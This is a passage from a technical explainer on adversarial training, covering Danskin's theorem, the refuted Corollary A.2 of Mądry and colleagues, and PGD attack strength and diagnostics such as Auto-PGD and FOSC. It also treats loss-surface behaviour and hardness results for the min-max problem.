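The proof traps the derivative between two bounds. Take a small step t > 0 in direction h. A change δ* that is a maximizer at θ is still an allowed change at θ + th, so φ(θ + th) is at least g(θ + th, δ*), while φ(θ) equals g(θ, δ*). Therefore

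[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ*) − g(θ, δ*)] / t

As t shrinks, the right-hand side tends to h·∇θ g(θ, δ*). This holds for every maximizer δ*, so the derivative is at least the largest of these limits.

For the upper bound, let δₜ be a maximizer at θ + th. It need not be one at θ, so φ(θ) is at least g(θ, δₜ), and

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≤ [g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ)] / t

By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side equals h·∇θ g at δₜ and some point between θ and θ + th. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the changes δₜ converges to a point δ₀ in S as t approaches 0, and because g is continuous, δ₀ is a maximizer at θ. The gradient is also continuous, so the upper bound approaches h·∇θ g(θ, δ₀) along this subsequence. This limit is no larger than the lower bound, so the two bounds are equal in the limit.

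The usual norm balls are compact, so standard adversarial training meets the compactness condition. Other adversaries can fail it. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) lets the adversary pick a probability distribution over changes instead of a single change. The set of such distributions may not be compact, so the paper proves its own version of the theorem under separate assumptions.

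### One maximizer, and the convex case

If δ* is the only maximizer, the formula reduces to φ′(θ; h) = h·∇θ g(θ, δ*). Then φ is differentiable at θ, and its gradient is the loss gradient at the attacked input. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero. Sinha and colleagues guarantee a unique maximizer by subtracting from the loss a strong enough penalty on the size of the perturbation.

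Papers often state this gradient formula without the condition. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for instance, gives the gradient of the maximum as the gradient at the maximizer without requiring the maximizer to be unique. Its adversary may choose a perturbation from any of several norm balls, and the worst perturbations from two of the balls can easily cause the same loss.

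For losses that are convex in θ, a version of the theorem due to Dimitri Bertsekas covers the case of several maximizers. It states that φ is convex and that its subgradients are the gradients of the loss in θ at the maximizers, together with all their weighted averages. A subgradient at θ is a vector v for which φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) at every point θ′. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* accordingly describes the training step as a subgradient update.

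Even a tiny step along −v can raise φ. If φ is convex, though, a small enough step brings θ closer to every point where φ is lower, so repeated steps of decreasing size can approach a minimum even if some of them raise φ. Cevher points out that the adversarial problem isn't generally convex in the parameters, so this guarantee doesn't hold for a network.

### The error in Corollary A.2

Mądry and colleagues made a stronger claim in an appendix. Their Corollary A.2 states that if δ̄ is any maximizer and ∇θ L(θ, x + δ̄, y) is nonzero, the negative of this gradient is a descent direction for φ. The corollary does not require uniqueness or convexity.

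The proof takes h to be the gradient itself and applies Danskin's formula. One of the maximizers is δ̄, so the maximum is at least h·h:

φ′(θ; h) ≥ h·h = ‖∇θ L(θ, x + δ̄, y)‖² > 0

This is correct, and it means that the worst-case loss rises along h. The proof then concludes that the loss falls along −h. For a differentiable function that would follow, since reversing the direction reverses the sign of the derivative. But a maximum can have a kink, with the loss rising on both sides. The derivative along −h is

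φ′(θ; −h) = max over maximizers δ* of −h·∇θ g(θ, δ*) = −(min over maximizers δ* of h·∇θ g(θ, δ*))

It is negative only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximizer. The proof checks only δ̄.

Suppose there are two parameters and the adversary has two allowed changes, whose losses are a·θ and b·θ plus a common constant, with a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −1). Ignoring the constant, φ(θ) = max(a·θ, b·θ). At θ = (0, 0) both changes are maximizers, and their gradients are a and b. A step of −ηa lowers the first loss by 5η, because a·a = 5, but raises the second by η, because a·b = −1. A step of −ηb lowers the second loss by 2η and raises the first by η. So whichever maximizer the attack returns, the step raises the worst-case loss by η, for every step size η > 0.

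A direction that lowers both losses does exist. Along (−1, 0), each falls by η.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted Corollary A.2 in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. In their counterexample, a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, labels the corollary "proven wrong!" in his lecture slides and illustrates the failure with φ(θ) = |θ|, the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, δ = 1 is a maximizer with gradient 1, but −1 isn't a descent direction because θ = 0 is already the minimum. This is enough to refute the corollary, but the two-parameter example is more troubling for training because a better direction is available there and neither gradient points to it.

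### Combining several maximizers

In the example, the weighted averages of the gradients a and b are the vectors (1, s) with s between −1 and 2, which form the convex hull of the two gradients. The shortest of these vectors is (1, 0), which equals one third of a plus two thirds of b. Its negative, (−1, 0), is the descent direction.

In general, if the shortest vector v in the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximizers is nonzero, φ falls at least as fast along −v as along any other direction of the same length. Every gradient in the hull has an inner product of at least ‖v‖² with v, because otherwise moving from v slightly towards that gradient would give a shorter vector in the hull. By Danskin's formula, φ therefore initially falls along −v at a rate of at least ‖v‖². If v is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order. This is the case in the |θ| example at θ = 0, where the hull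 is the interval from −1 to 1.

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which applies this reading of the theorem. It searches for many maximizers instead of one and combines their gradients to find a descent direction. Training with five perturbations per image, each found with seven-step PGD, takes about 40 gradient computations per image, compared with eight for ordinary PGD training.

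The combination of gradients has to be chosen for the whole batch at once. Suppose one image has two maximizers with gradients (1, 10) and (1, −10), and a second image has one maximizer with gradient (0, 1). The shortest convex combination of the first image's gradients is (1, 0), and adding the second image's gradient gives (1, 1). A step of −η(1, 1) raises the first image's worst-case loss by 9η and lowers the second's by only η. The shortest vector in the convex hull of the summed gradients is (1, 0), and a step of −η(1, 0) lowers the first loss by η and leaves the second unchanged.

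Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10. The theory behind DDi doesn't cover several standard parts of image classifiers and their training. ReLU units have kinks. Batch normalization rescales each unit's output using the mean and variance over the batch, so one image's loss depends on the changes made to the others. Momentum makes the optimizer follow a running average of past gradients instead of the direction DDi computes. With smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD training early on and was more stable.

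PGD training still did better than DDi on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, the kind most people had been training. Latorre and colleagues report this limitation and add that current theory can't explain it. Cevher's later slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show an experiment that puts batch normalization, ReLU and momentum back, and leave open whether hand-tuning would improve DDi. If uphill steps were the main obstacle in ordinary PGD training, correcting the direction should have helped on these networks too.

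A later paper that Cevher co-authored, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), also found no lasting advantage in tests on text classifiers. The models classified film reviews, and the attacks altered words or characters. Some training methods make a classifier so overconfident that its probabilities barely change when the text does, which gives the attack little to guide its search. To remove this effect, the study divided the model's scores by a constant, called a temperature, that matched its confidence to its accuracy. This doesn't change which class has the highest score. The study then attacked the rescaled model and tested the original model on the resulting texts.

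| Training | TextFooler | TextFooler after rescaling | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| PGD | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

The columns give accuracy under a word-substitution attack and a character-editing attack. DDi seemed to add eight or nine points to ordinary training, but after rescaling the differences were under two points, well within DDi's reported spread of about three points. PGD training also lost most of its advantage. The ordinary and PGD rows used normalized gradients, which can cause overconfidence, so even the ordinary model looked much more robust than it was. None of this bears directly on the CIFAR-10 result, which concerned images and different attacks.

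### Ties at almost no parameters, but often at the minimum

Ties between maximizers with different gradients are rare, so Corollary A.2 holds at almost every θ. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near any point. Rademacher's theorem then implies that φ is differentiable everywhere except on a set of θ with zero volume. Wherever φ is differentiable, reversing the direction h reverses the sign of the directional derivative. By Danskin's formula, the largest and smallest values of h·∇θ g over the maximizers are then equal for every h, so all the maximizers have the same gradient. Parameters that start at random are unlikely to land exactly on a point where the corollary fails.

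A tie between perturbations breaks the corollary only if their gradients in θ differ. Cevher's slides show that perturbations found from different starting points stay a clear distance apart and have similar losses, and Cevher concludes that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. But perturbations that are far apart can still have the same gradient in θ, so finding many of them doesn't by itself show that the corollary fails.

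However, training takes steps of finite size, and a near-tie causes much the same trouble as an exact one. In the two-parameter example, start at θ = (0, 0.001) instead of the origin. Now a·θ = 0.002 and b·θ = −0.001, so the first change is the only maximizer and −a is a descent direction. But a step of −ηa lowers φ only if η is below 0.003. With η = 0.01, the second loss becomes the larger one and φ rises from 0.002 to 0.009. Close to the tie, the range of step sizes that lower φ shrinks in proportion to the distance from the tie.

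Minimizing a maximum also tends to lead to ties, because training lowers whichever loss is currently largest until another becomes equally large. Further progress must then lower both. The linear regression example with one training point, target 1 and input length 1 ends in such a tie. Let w be the weight along the input and let the adversary scale the prediction by up to 10% either way, so the loss is (1 − w(1 + δ))² with δ between −0.1 and 0.1. The minimum of the worst-case loss φ is at w = 1, where δ = 0.1 and δ = −0.1 both give a loss of 0.01. Their gradients in w are 0.22 and −0.18, so a small gradient descent step using either one moves w away from the minimum and increases φ.

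With a small perturbation budget and more weights than examples, adversarial training makes a linear regression fit its training data exactly. The adversary then raises the loss equally by pushing a prediction up or down, so each training example is tied between two opposite changes. Ties also occur when a weight in a linear classifier is exactly zero, because the adversary can change the corresponding input by any allowed amount without affecting the score, and each choice gives a different gradient. The ℓ1 norm in the worst-case loss can drive weights to zero, so these ties are not unusual.

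Averaging over many images makes a step less likely to raise the worst-case loss. Write G for the average gradient over the batch with the changes that the attack found, and G′ for the average with any other choice of maximizers. A step along −G lowers the average worst-case loss if G·G′ is positive for every such choice. This holds whenever switching maximizers changes the average gradient by less than the length of G. If one image in a batch of 128 has tied maximizers, switching between them changes the average by only 1/128 of the difference between their gradients, which is harmless while G is large. Near a minimum, the gradients of different images mostly cancel and G is small, so the same tie can make the step raise the loss.

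### Why uphill steps may not matter much

According to Cevher's 2023 lecture, the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice. The two-parameter example suggests one reason. Start from the tie at (0, 0), let the attack return the first change, and then keep using the gradient at whichever change is worse:

| Steps | Gradient used | θ | a·θ | b·θ | φ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
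| 1 | a | (−η, −2η) | −5η | η | η |
| 2 | b | (−2η, −η) | −4η | −η | −η |
| 3 | b | (−3η, 0) | −3η | −3η | −3η |

The first step raises the worst-case loss by η, but after three steps it has fallen by 3η, the same as after three steps along (−1, 0). Over the cycle, the trainer uses a once and b twice, in proportion to their weights in the shortest vector in the convex hull. Rerunning the attack after every update combines the gradients over successive steps, whereas DDi combines them within a single step, using several times as much computation.

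The losses in this example are linear in θ, so φ is convex, and the subgradient argument explains the recovery. For a network, φ isn't guaranteed to be convex. The example makes it plausible that alternating between changes works well enough, but it doesn't prove that a particular training run reduces the worst-case loss.

### Kinks in the network

Danskin's theorem requires the gradient of the loss in θ to be continuous. In networks with ReLU or max-pooling units it isn't. For example, the slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the points of discontinuity have measure zero, so training will never encounter them.

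That argument is reasonable for a fixed input, since parameters that put a unit exactly at its kink are exceptional. But the adversary searches for the input with the highest loss, and the highest point of a piecewise linear function is often at a corner. As the parameters change, the maximizer moves with the corner, so it may stay on a kink for a whole range of parameters.

Suppose the loss is 2 + 0.3θ − |δ − θ|, with δ between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units that share the parameter θ can produce the absolute value. For every θ strictly between −1 and 1, the maximizer is δ = θ, at the kink, so the worst-case loss is 2 + 0.3θ and its slope is 0.3. If the attack stops at δ = θ − 0.001, the loss is 0.001 below the maximum, but the gradient in θ with δ held fixed is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. A gradient descent step therefore increases θ, which raises the worst-case loss.

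If the attack stops just beyond the kink, the gradient is 1.3. An attack that lands on each side equally often gives the correct slope, 0.3, on average. Random starting points may therefore help in the same way as alternating between maximizers, if the attack isn't biased towards one side.

### Approximate maximizers and the smaller threat set

Even for a smooth loss, PGD usually does not reach the true maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* acknowledges that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" when the inner solution is inexact, and instead cites the good empirical robustness of the trained networks. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the quality of the inner solution directly affects the outer minimization.

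A loss close to the maximum doesn't guarantee a gradient close to the true one. In the earlier example g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, suppose θ = 0.05 and the attack returns δ = −0.05 instead of 0.05. Its loss is only 0.005 below the maximum, but its gradient is −0.05 when the true gradient is 0.05, so a descent step increases φ. In this smooth example, an attack that misses the maximizer by e has a loss e²/2 below the maximum and a gradient error of e, so cutting the gradient error by a factor of 10 requires a loss gap 100 times smaller. In the kinked example, the gradient error doesn't shrink as the loss gap closes. The error matters most near a minimum of φ, where the true gradient is small.

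Mądry and colleagues offer a different argument for local maxima. If PGD finds a change that maximizes the loss only locally, one can choose a smaller set S′ within S on which it is the global maximizer. They argue that, by Danskin's theorem applied to S′, the gradient gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss against an adversary restricted to S′. If the change is a true adversarial example, training on it lowers the loss at that example, which makes progress towards a robust model.

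φ over S′ is only a lower bound on φ over S, so reducing it can increase the true worst-case loss. Suppose the attack finds a change with loss 2.0 and gradient b = (1, −1) but misses another with loss 2.1 and gradient a = (1, 2). A step of −0.1b reduces the first loss to 1.8 but raises the second to 2.2, so the worst-case loss over S rises even though the worst-case loss over S′ falls.

The argument supports any attack, because S′ can consist of the single change that the attack returned, which is then trivially the maximizer over S′. The conclusion is only that a gradient step at an input lowers the loss at that input, which is equally true of FGSM examples and random noise. Networks trained on FGSM examples at ε = 8 had no robust accuracy against PGD, so lowering the loss on the particular changes found is not enough. The argument also needs the premise that PGD's local maxima are representative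 of all the others.

As experimental support, Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training. This shows that the updates lower the loss found by the training attack, and Danskin's theorem isn't needed for that. Their FGSM-trained networks also reached a very low loss on FGSM examples. Stronger evidence is that the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by only a few points under longer attacks and attacks using different loss functions.

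### The gradient of the loss under a given attack

Another response is to drop the exact maximum from the objective. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* notes that an adversary with limited computation can't fully maximize a nonconcave loss, so it trains the minimizing player against a smooth algorithm that the adversary runs.

If A(θ) is the change that such an algorithm returns, the objective becomes g(θ, A(θ)). The chain rule again gives two terms, but the second no longer vanishes, because A(θ) isn't a maximizer and moving it slightly affects the loss. Computing the exact gradient therefore requires differentiating through the steps of the attack.

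From a fixed starting point, the usual PGD attack with sign steps returns the same perturbation for all nearby θ until a sign in its path flips. Away from these flips, holding the perturbation fixed gives the exact gradient of the loss under the attack. At a flip, the perturbation and the loss can jump. FGSM has the same property, so its training gradient is also exact for its own objective at almost every θ. Errors in the gradient therefore did not cause FGSM-trained networks to fail.

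## Measurements of the inner maximization

PGD training depends on PGD getting close to the true worst-case loss. No theorem guarantees this for a deep network, so researchers have to test it by measuring the loss inside the threat set. They have attacked the same image from many starting points, compared attacks on the same network, and examined the gradient at the point where an attack stops. They have also measured how the worst-case loss varies with the parameters.

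### PGD from 100,000 starting points

Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each one. They attacked both an ordinarily trained network and a PGD-trained one, running every attack until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. These losses were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

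The distance between the end points of the attacks was about what would be expected for two random points in the ball, which is a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255. The changes that led to two end points were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between the two points, the loss was lower in the middle than at either end, though still well above the loss at a random point. PGD was therefore finding many separate local maxima with similar loss. Some of the changes it found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, which is impossible for an FGSM change.

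*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports, based on second derivatives, that the loss becomes roughly convex in the input near the training images within a few epochs (passes through the training data). A convex function on a ball reaches its maximum on the boundary and can have many local maxima there, so this result is consistent with the loss having many separate peaks.

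### The first-order conjecture

Based partly on these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients. If they are right, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with limited computation can break it.

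The restart experiment is evidence about the maxima PGD finds, but it can't establish the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. A random start leads to a maximum only if it lands in that maximum's basin, the set of points from which PGD climbs to it. A basin that spans 99% of the allowed range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would fill only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the ball's volume, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it.

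The runs also shared one loss function and one rule for choosing steps, so they could all have fallen short of the maximum for the same reason. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where this happened. A small network trained on MNIST with ε = 0.4 had an error rate of 8.6% under the 50-step PGD attack used in training and 10.9% under 100 steps. Auto-PGD, which uses the same loss and gradients but adjusts its step size, raised the error to 15.2%. A random-search attack that uses no gradients raised it to 19.6%.

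PGD was therefore weaker than other first-order attacks on this network. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where Auto-PGD raised the error of an 18-layer network from 55.0% to 57.3%.

### Why PGD stalls

One reason PGD can miss the inner maximum is its fixed step size. In the one-pixel example, PGD with steps of 2 never reached the peak at 3. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD to avoid this problem. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when the loss stops improving, each time returning to the best point found so far. The paper compared it with PGD with momentum on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, running PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes. At every step size, PGD tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached.

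Another cause is the cross-entropy loss. Let z be the network's scores for the classes (its logits) and p the corresponding probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the correct label y, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so small values do little harm unless the computer rounds them to zero, in which case the attack stops changing those pixels. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction.

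Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. On the original network, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant, as in the study of text classifiers, the same attack found many more errors.

An attack can also maximize a different function, such as the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score and is positive exactly when the network errs. Its gradient contains no probabilities that can vanish, but the size of the loss still depends on the scale of the scores. To remove this dependence, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes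 the margin loss to −200 but leaves the DLR at −0.5.

They compared the three losses on 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Loss the attack maximizes | PGD with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to five points, compared with one to two points for the better step rule. Some of the 43 defences obscure their gradients, so the gap for plain PGD training is probably smaller. With more than two classes, the point of highest cross-entropy need not be an error, which may also explain part of the gap. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that no single loss works equally well on all robust networks, and its attack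 switches between losses during a run.

### Targeted restarts

Random restarts can fail even on a linear model if it has more than two classes. Each wrong class then has its own worst change, and an attack may climb towards the wrong one. Suppose the input is a single number that the adversary can change by up to 1 in either direction, and the scores of two wrong classes minus the correct score are

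−1 + 0.8δ and −1 − 1.2δ

The first difference is at most −0.2, so the adversary can never make the first wrong class win. The second reaches 0.2 at δ = −1, where the model misclassifies the input. An attack on the margin loss follows whichever difference is larger. From any positive start, it climbs to δ = 1 and stops there, missing the error. Two random starts therefore find the error only 75% of the time.

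*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) uses this kind of example to motivate MultiTargeted, an attack that aims each restart at a different wrong class. The paper proves that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear model if it makes at least one restart per wrong class. In a million random three-class linear models, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the vulnerable inputs, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. MultiTargeted succeeded on all the vulnerable inputs.

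The proof does not cover deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues note that ordinary PGD does better in some constructed cases. On the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy from the published 89.3% to 88.36% on MNIST and from 45.8% to 44.03% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings reached 88.21% on MNIST, so the gain there didn't depend on targeting. The original attacks had missed errors on only one or two percent of the test images.

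### A stationarity measure for the attack

Comparing attacks reveals a gap only when someone has a stronger attack. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* proposes a measure that needs only the gradient at the point where the attack stopped. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

FOSC(δ) = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ)·g

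This is the largest further increase in the loss that a straight-line approximation at x + δ predicts for any move within the threat set. For an ℓ∞ ball, the best δ′ is ε sign(g), so

FOSC(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

For example, take ε = 0.1, a gradient of (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and a current change of (0.1, 0.05, −0.1). The L1 norm of the gradient times ε is 0.1, and the inner product of the change and the gradient is 0.035, so the FOSC is 0.065. The first coordinate contributes nothing because it is at the limit its gradient points to. The second contributes 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 and the third 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The FOSC is zero when every coordinate with a nonzero gradient is at the limit its gradient points to, or when the whole gradient is zero.

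If the loss were concave over the threat set, the true maximum could exceed the current loss by at most the FOSC. For a network, the FOSC can be zero at a poor local maximum. It can also be zero because the gradient has vanished, so it can't detect the problem with large scores. The FOSC can also be positive at the true maximum if the loss has a kink there. At the peak of the one-pixel example, the slope is 0.1 on one side and −0.1 on the other, so the FOSC is 0.5 or 1.1, depending on which slope is used.

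The paper tested the measure on an 8-layer network for CIFAR-10. Attacked images with a lower FOSC had a higher average loss, and the network misclassified more of them. The paper then trained networks with different PGD step sizes. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the FOSC values of their training examples were the most concentrated near zero. The loss distributions were almost identical across step sizes, so the loss would have been a poor guide to which training attack worked best.

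Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found that loss curves can be misleading. Two small networks, trained on images of clothing with ε = 0.1 and 0.2, had similar average loss curves under PGD but substantially different robust accuracies. The number of attack steps before the first error separated them more clearly. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single small architecture.

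### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

FOSC values were lower after 10 epochs than after 60 or 100, so PGD seemed to solve the inner problem more precisely early in training. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* interprets this as early overfitting to strong attacks. A simpler explanation is also possible, since the FOSC shrinks with the gradient and the scores of a barely trained network may hardly depend on the input.

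A training experiment gives better evidence that the inner maximization does not need to be precise early in training. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved the final robustness. The later PGD attacks also improved, with the share of examples with a FOSC below 0.1 rising from less than 30% to more than 35%.

The paper turned this into a schedule called dynamic training, which stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold that decreases from 0.5 to zero during training. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.7%, compared with the 45.8% reported by Mądry and colleagues. This 2.9-point gain shrank to 0.5 points under an attack on the margin loss (47.3% against 46.8%), and clean accuracy was about two points lower.

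Training only with FGSM can fail, as the CIFAR-10 experiments showed. The failure is called catastrophic overfitting when robustness to multi-step attacks disappears suddenly during training. *SORA* (2026) plots the loss around images after catastrophic overfitting, for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets. In all three, the loss has a bump close to the clean image and flattens further along the FGSM direction. FGSM steps over the bump, as in the one-pixel example.

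### The loss surface in parameter space

Training moves across a different surface, the worst-case loss as a function of the parameters. Liu and colleagues studied how this surface changes with ε. They illustrate it with one weight θ, an input of 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^θ), which falls as θ becomes more negative. With an adversary, the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|))

Just below θ = 0, the slope of the loss is (1 − ε)/2. Without an adversary (ε = 0), the slope is 0.5, and gradient descent moves θ quickly in the right direction. At ε = 0.6 the slope is 0.2, so θ moves more slowly. At ε = 1.2 it is −0.1, so descent pushes θ back to zero, where the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights are optimal for any linear classifier once ε is large enough.

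The theorem doesn't apply to networks, but they usually start with weights close to zero and behave similarly. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger ε gave smaller gradients, less movement away from the starting point and a slower fall in training error. ReLU units that output zero for every input can also stop training. No attack affects these units, so adversarial training favours them, but no gradient passes through a layer made up entirely of them.

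Late in training, the effect of ε on the gradient reverses. In the example, the slope at θ = 0 jumps by exactly ε, from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, because the worst change to the input switches sides. More generally, two maximizers in the same ball can be up to 2ε apart, so if the parameter gradient changes by at most M per unit change in the input, it can jump by up to 2εM between almost identical parameters. Liu and colleagues found that gradients in the last 2,000 updates were almost zero in ordinary training but grew with ε in adversarial training, which suggests that the parameters were still bouncing around.

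They also measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, and found sharper minima at larger ε. To check whether jumping maximizers were involved, they moved the parameters a short way in opposite directions and compared the attacks at the two points. The attacks found nearly the same perturbations along a random direction, but very different ones along the direction of greatest curvature, where the error under attack also rose steeply. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found the same dependence on ε for an adversary who may alter only a limited number of pixels.

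If a large ε makes early training difficult, raising it gradually should help. Liu and colleagues increased ε from zero during the early epochs. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, this lowered the highest error under any of their attacks from 19.6% to about 17%. The gain for the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network was only one to two percentage points. A similar warm-up of the learning rate did not help as much.

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so descent diverges when λ exceeds 2/η. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. But Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, found that in adversarial training sharpness rises at first, then oscillates downwards and ends well below 2/η. They saw this with several architectures, datasets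 and attacks.

This doesn't contradict the finding that a larger ε leads to sharper minima, because Liu and colleagues compared the end points of different runs, while Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness during each run. Feng and Paudice also computed the curvature with the adversarial examples held fixed. That leaves out the kinks where the maximizer switches, so low sharpness doesn't mean the worst-case loss is smooth. For example, |θ| has no curvature on either side of zero, yet gradient descent with a fixed step keeps jumping back and forth across its minimum.

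## Proofs of convergence and of hardness

A theorem about the min-max problem applies to every network that meets its assumptions, while measurements apply only to the networks and attacks tested. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on whether real networks meet those assumptions. What can be proved depends mostly on whether the loss is convex in the parameters θ and whether it is concave in the change δ.

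### Four kinds of min-max problem

A concave function is a convex function turned upside down, so each of its local maxima is global and an attack that keeps climbing finds the worst change. The two properties give four cases:

| In θ | In δ | Example | Guarantee for gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Concave | The workshop's constraint with uncertain machine times | Global optimum |
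| Convex | Not concave | A linear classifier under attack | Global optimum, if the worst change can be computed |
| Not convex | Concave | A network trained against a weighted list of fixed images | A nearly stationary point |
| Not convex | Not concave | A network trained against a norm ball | None in general |

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) summarizes the classical theory for the convex-concave case. A solution always exists if the sets of allowed choices are convex, closed and bounded, and gradient methods approach it at a polynomial rate.

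Linear classifiers fall outside this case because their logistic loss is convex in δ, not concave. Their min-max problem can still be solved only because the worst change has an exact formula, which deep networks lack.

### NP-completeness of the inner problem

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits, such as an ℓ∞ ball, makes the output meet a given linear condition, such as a wrong class scoring highest. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a "yes" quickly when given evidence. Here the evidence is an adversarial example, which can be checked by running the network once. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and no known method answers all of them in polynomial time.

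Katz and colleagues encoded logical formulas as networks. A simplified version uses a formula with n variables and m clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three terms is true. A term is a variable or its negation. Let the inputs x₁ to xₙ range from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, and let the network compute

Σ |2xᵢ − 1| + Σ min(1, sum of the clause's three terms)

The first sum runs over variables and the second over clauses, with 1 − xᵢ standing for the negation of xᵢ. One layer of ReLU units can compute both sums. Each variable contributes at most 1, and exactly 1 only if it equals 0 or 1. With such inputs, a clause contributes 1 only if it is true. The output can therefore reach n + m if and only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. A fast, exact method for the inner maximization would solve every such formula, including those with 50 variables, which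 have about 10¹⁵ possible assignments.

The theorem concerns methods that must be right for every network and input. It doesn't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. It also doesn't rule out attacks that usually get close to the maximum, or verification methods that sometimes return "unknown".

### Hardness of finding a local solution

Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find global minima either, so a fairer target is a local solution. Daskalakis and colleagues define one as a pair (θ, δ) at which neither player can gain more than a tolerance τ by moving a distance of at most r while the other stays fixed.

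For minimization alone, such points are easy to find. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance and the loss lies between −1 and 1, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to H/τ. Each step from a point that is not yet good enough lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount, and because the loss is bounded, the number of such steps is limited. In a min-max problem, the adversary's steps raise the loss again, so no quantity falls steadily.

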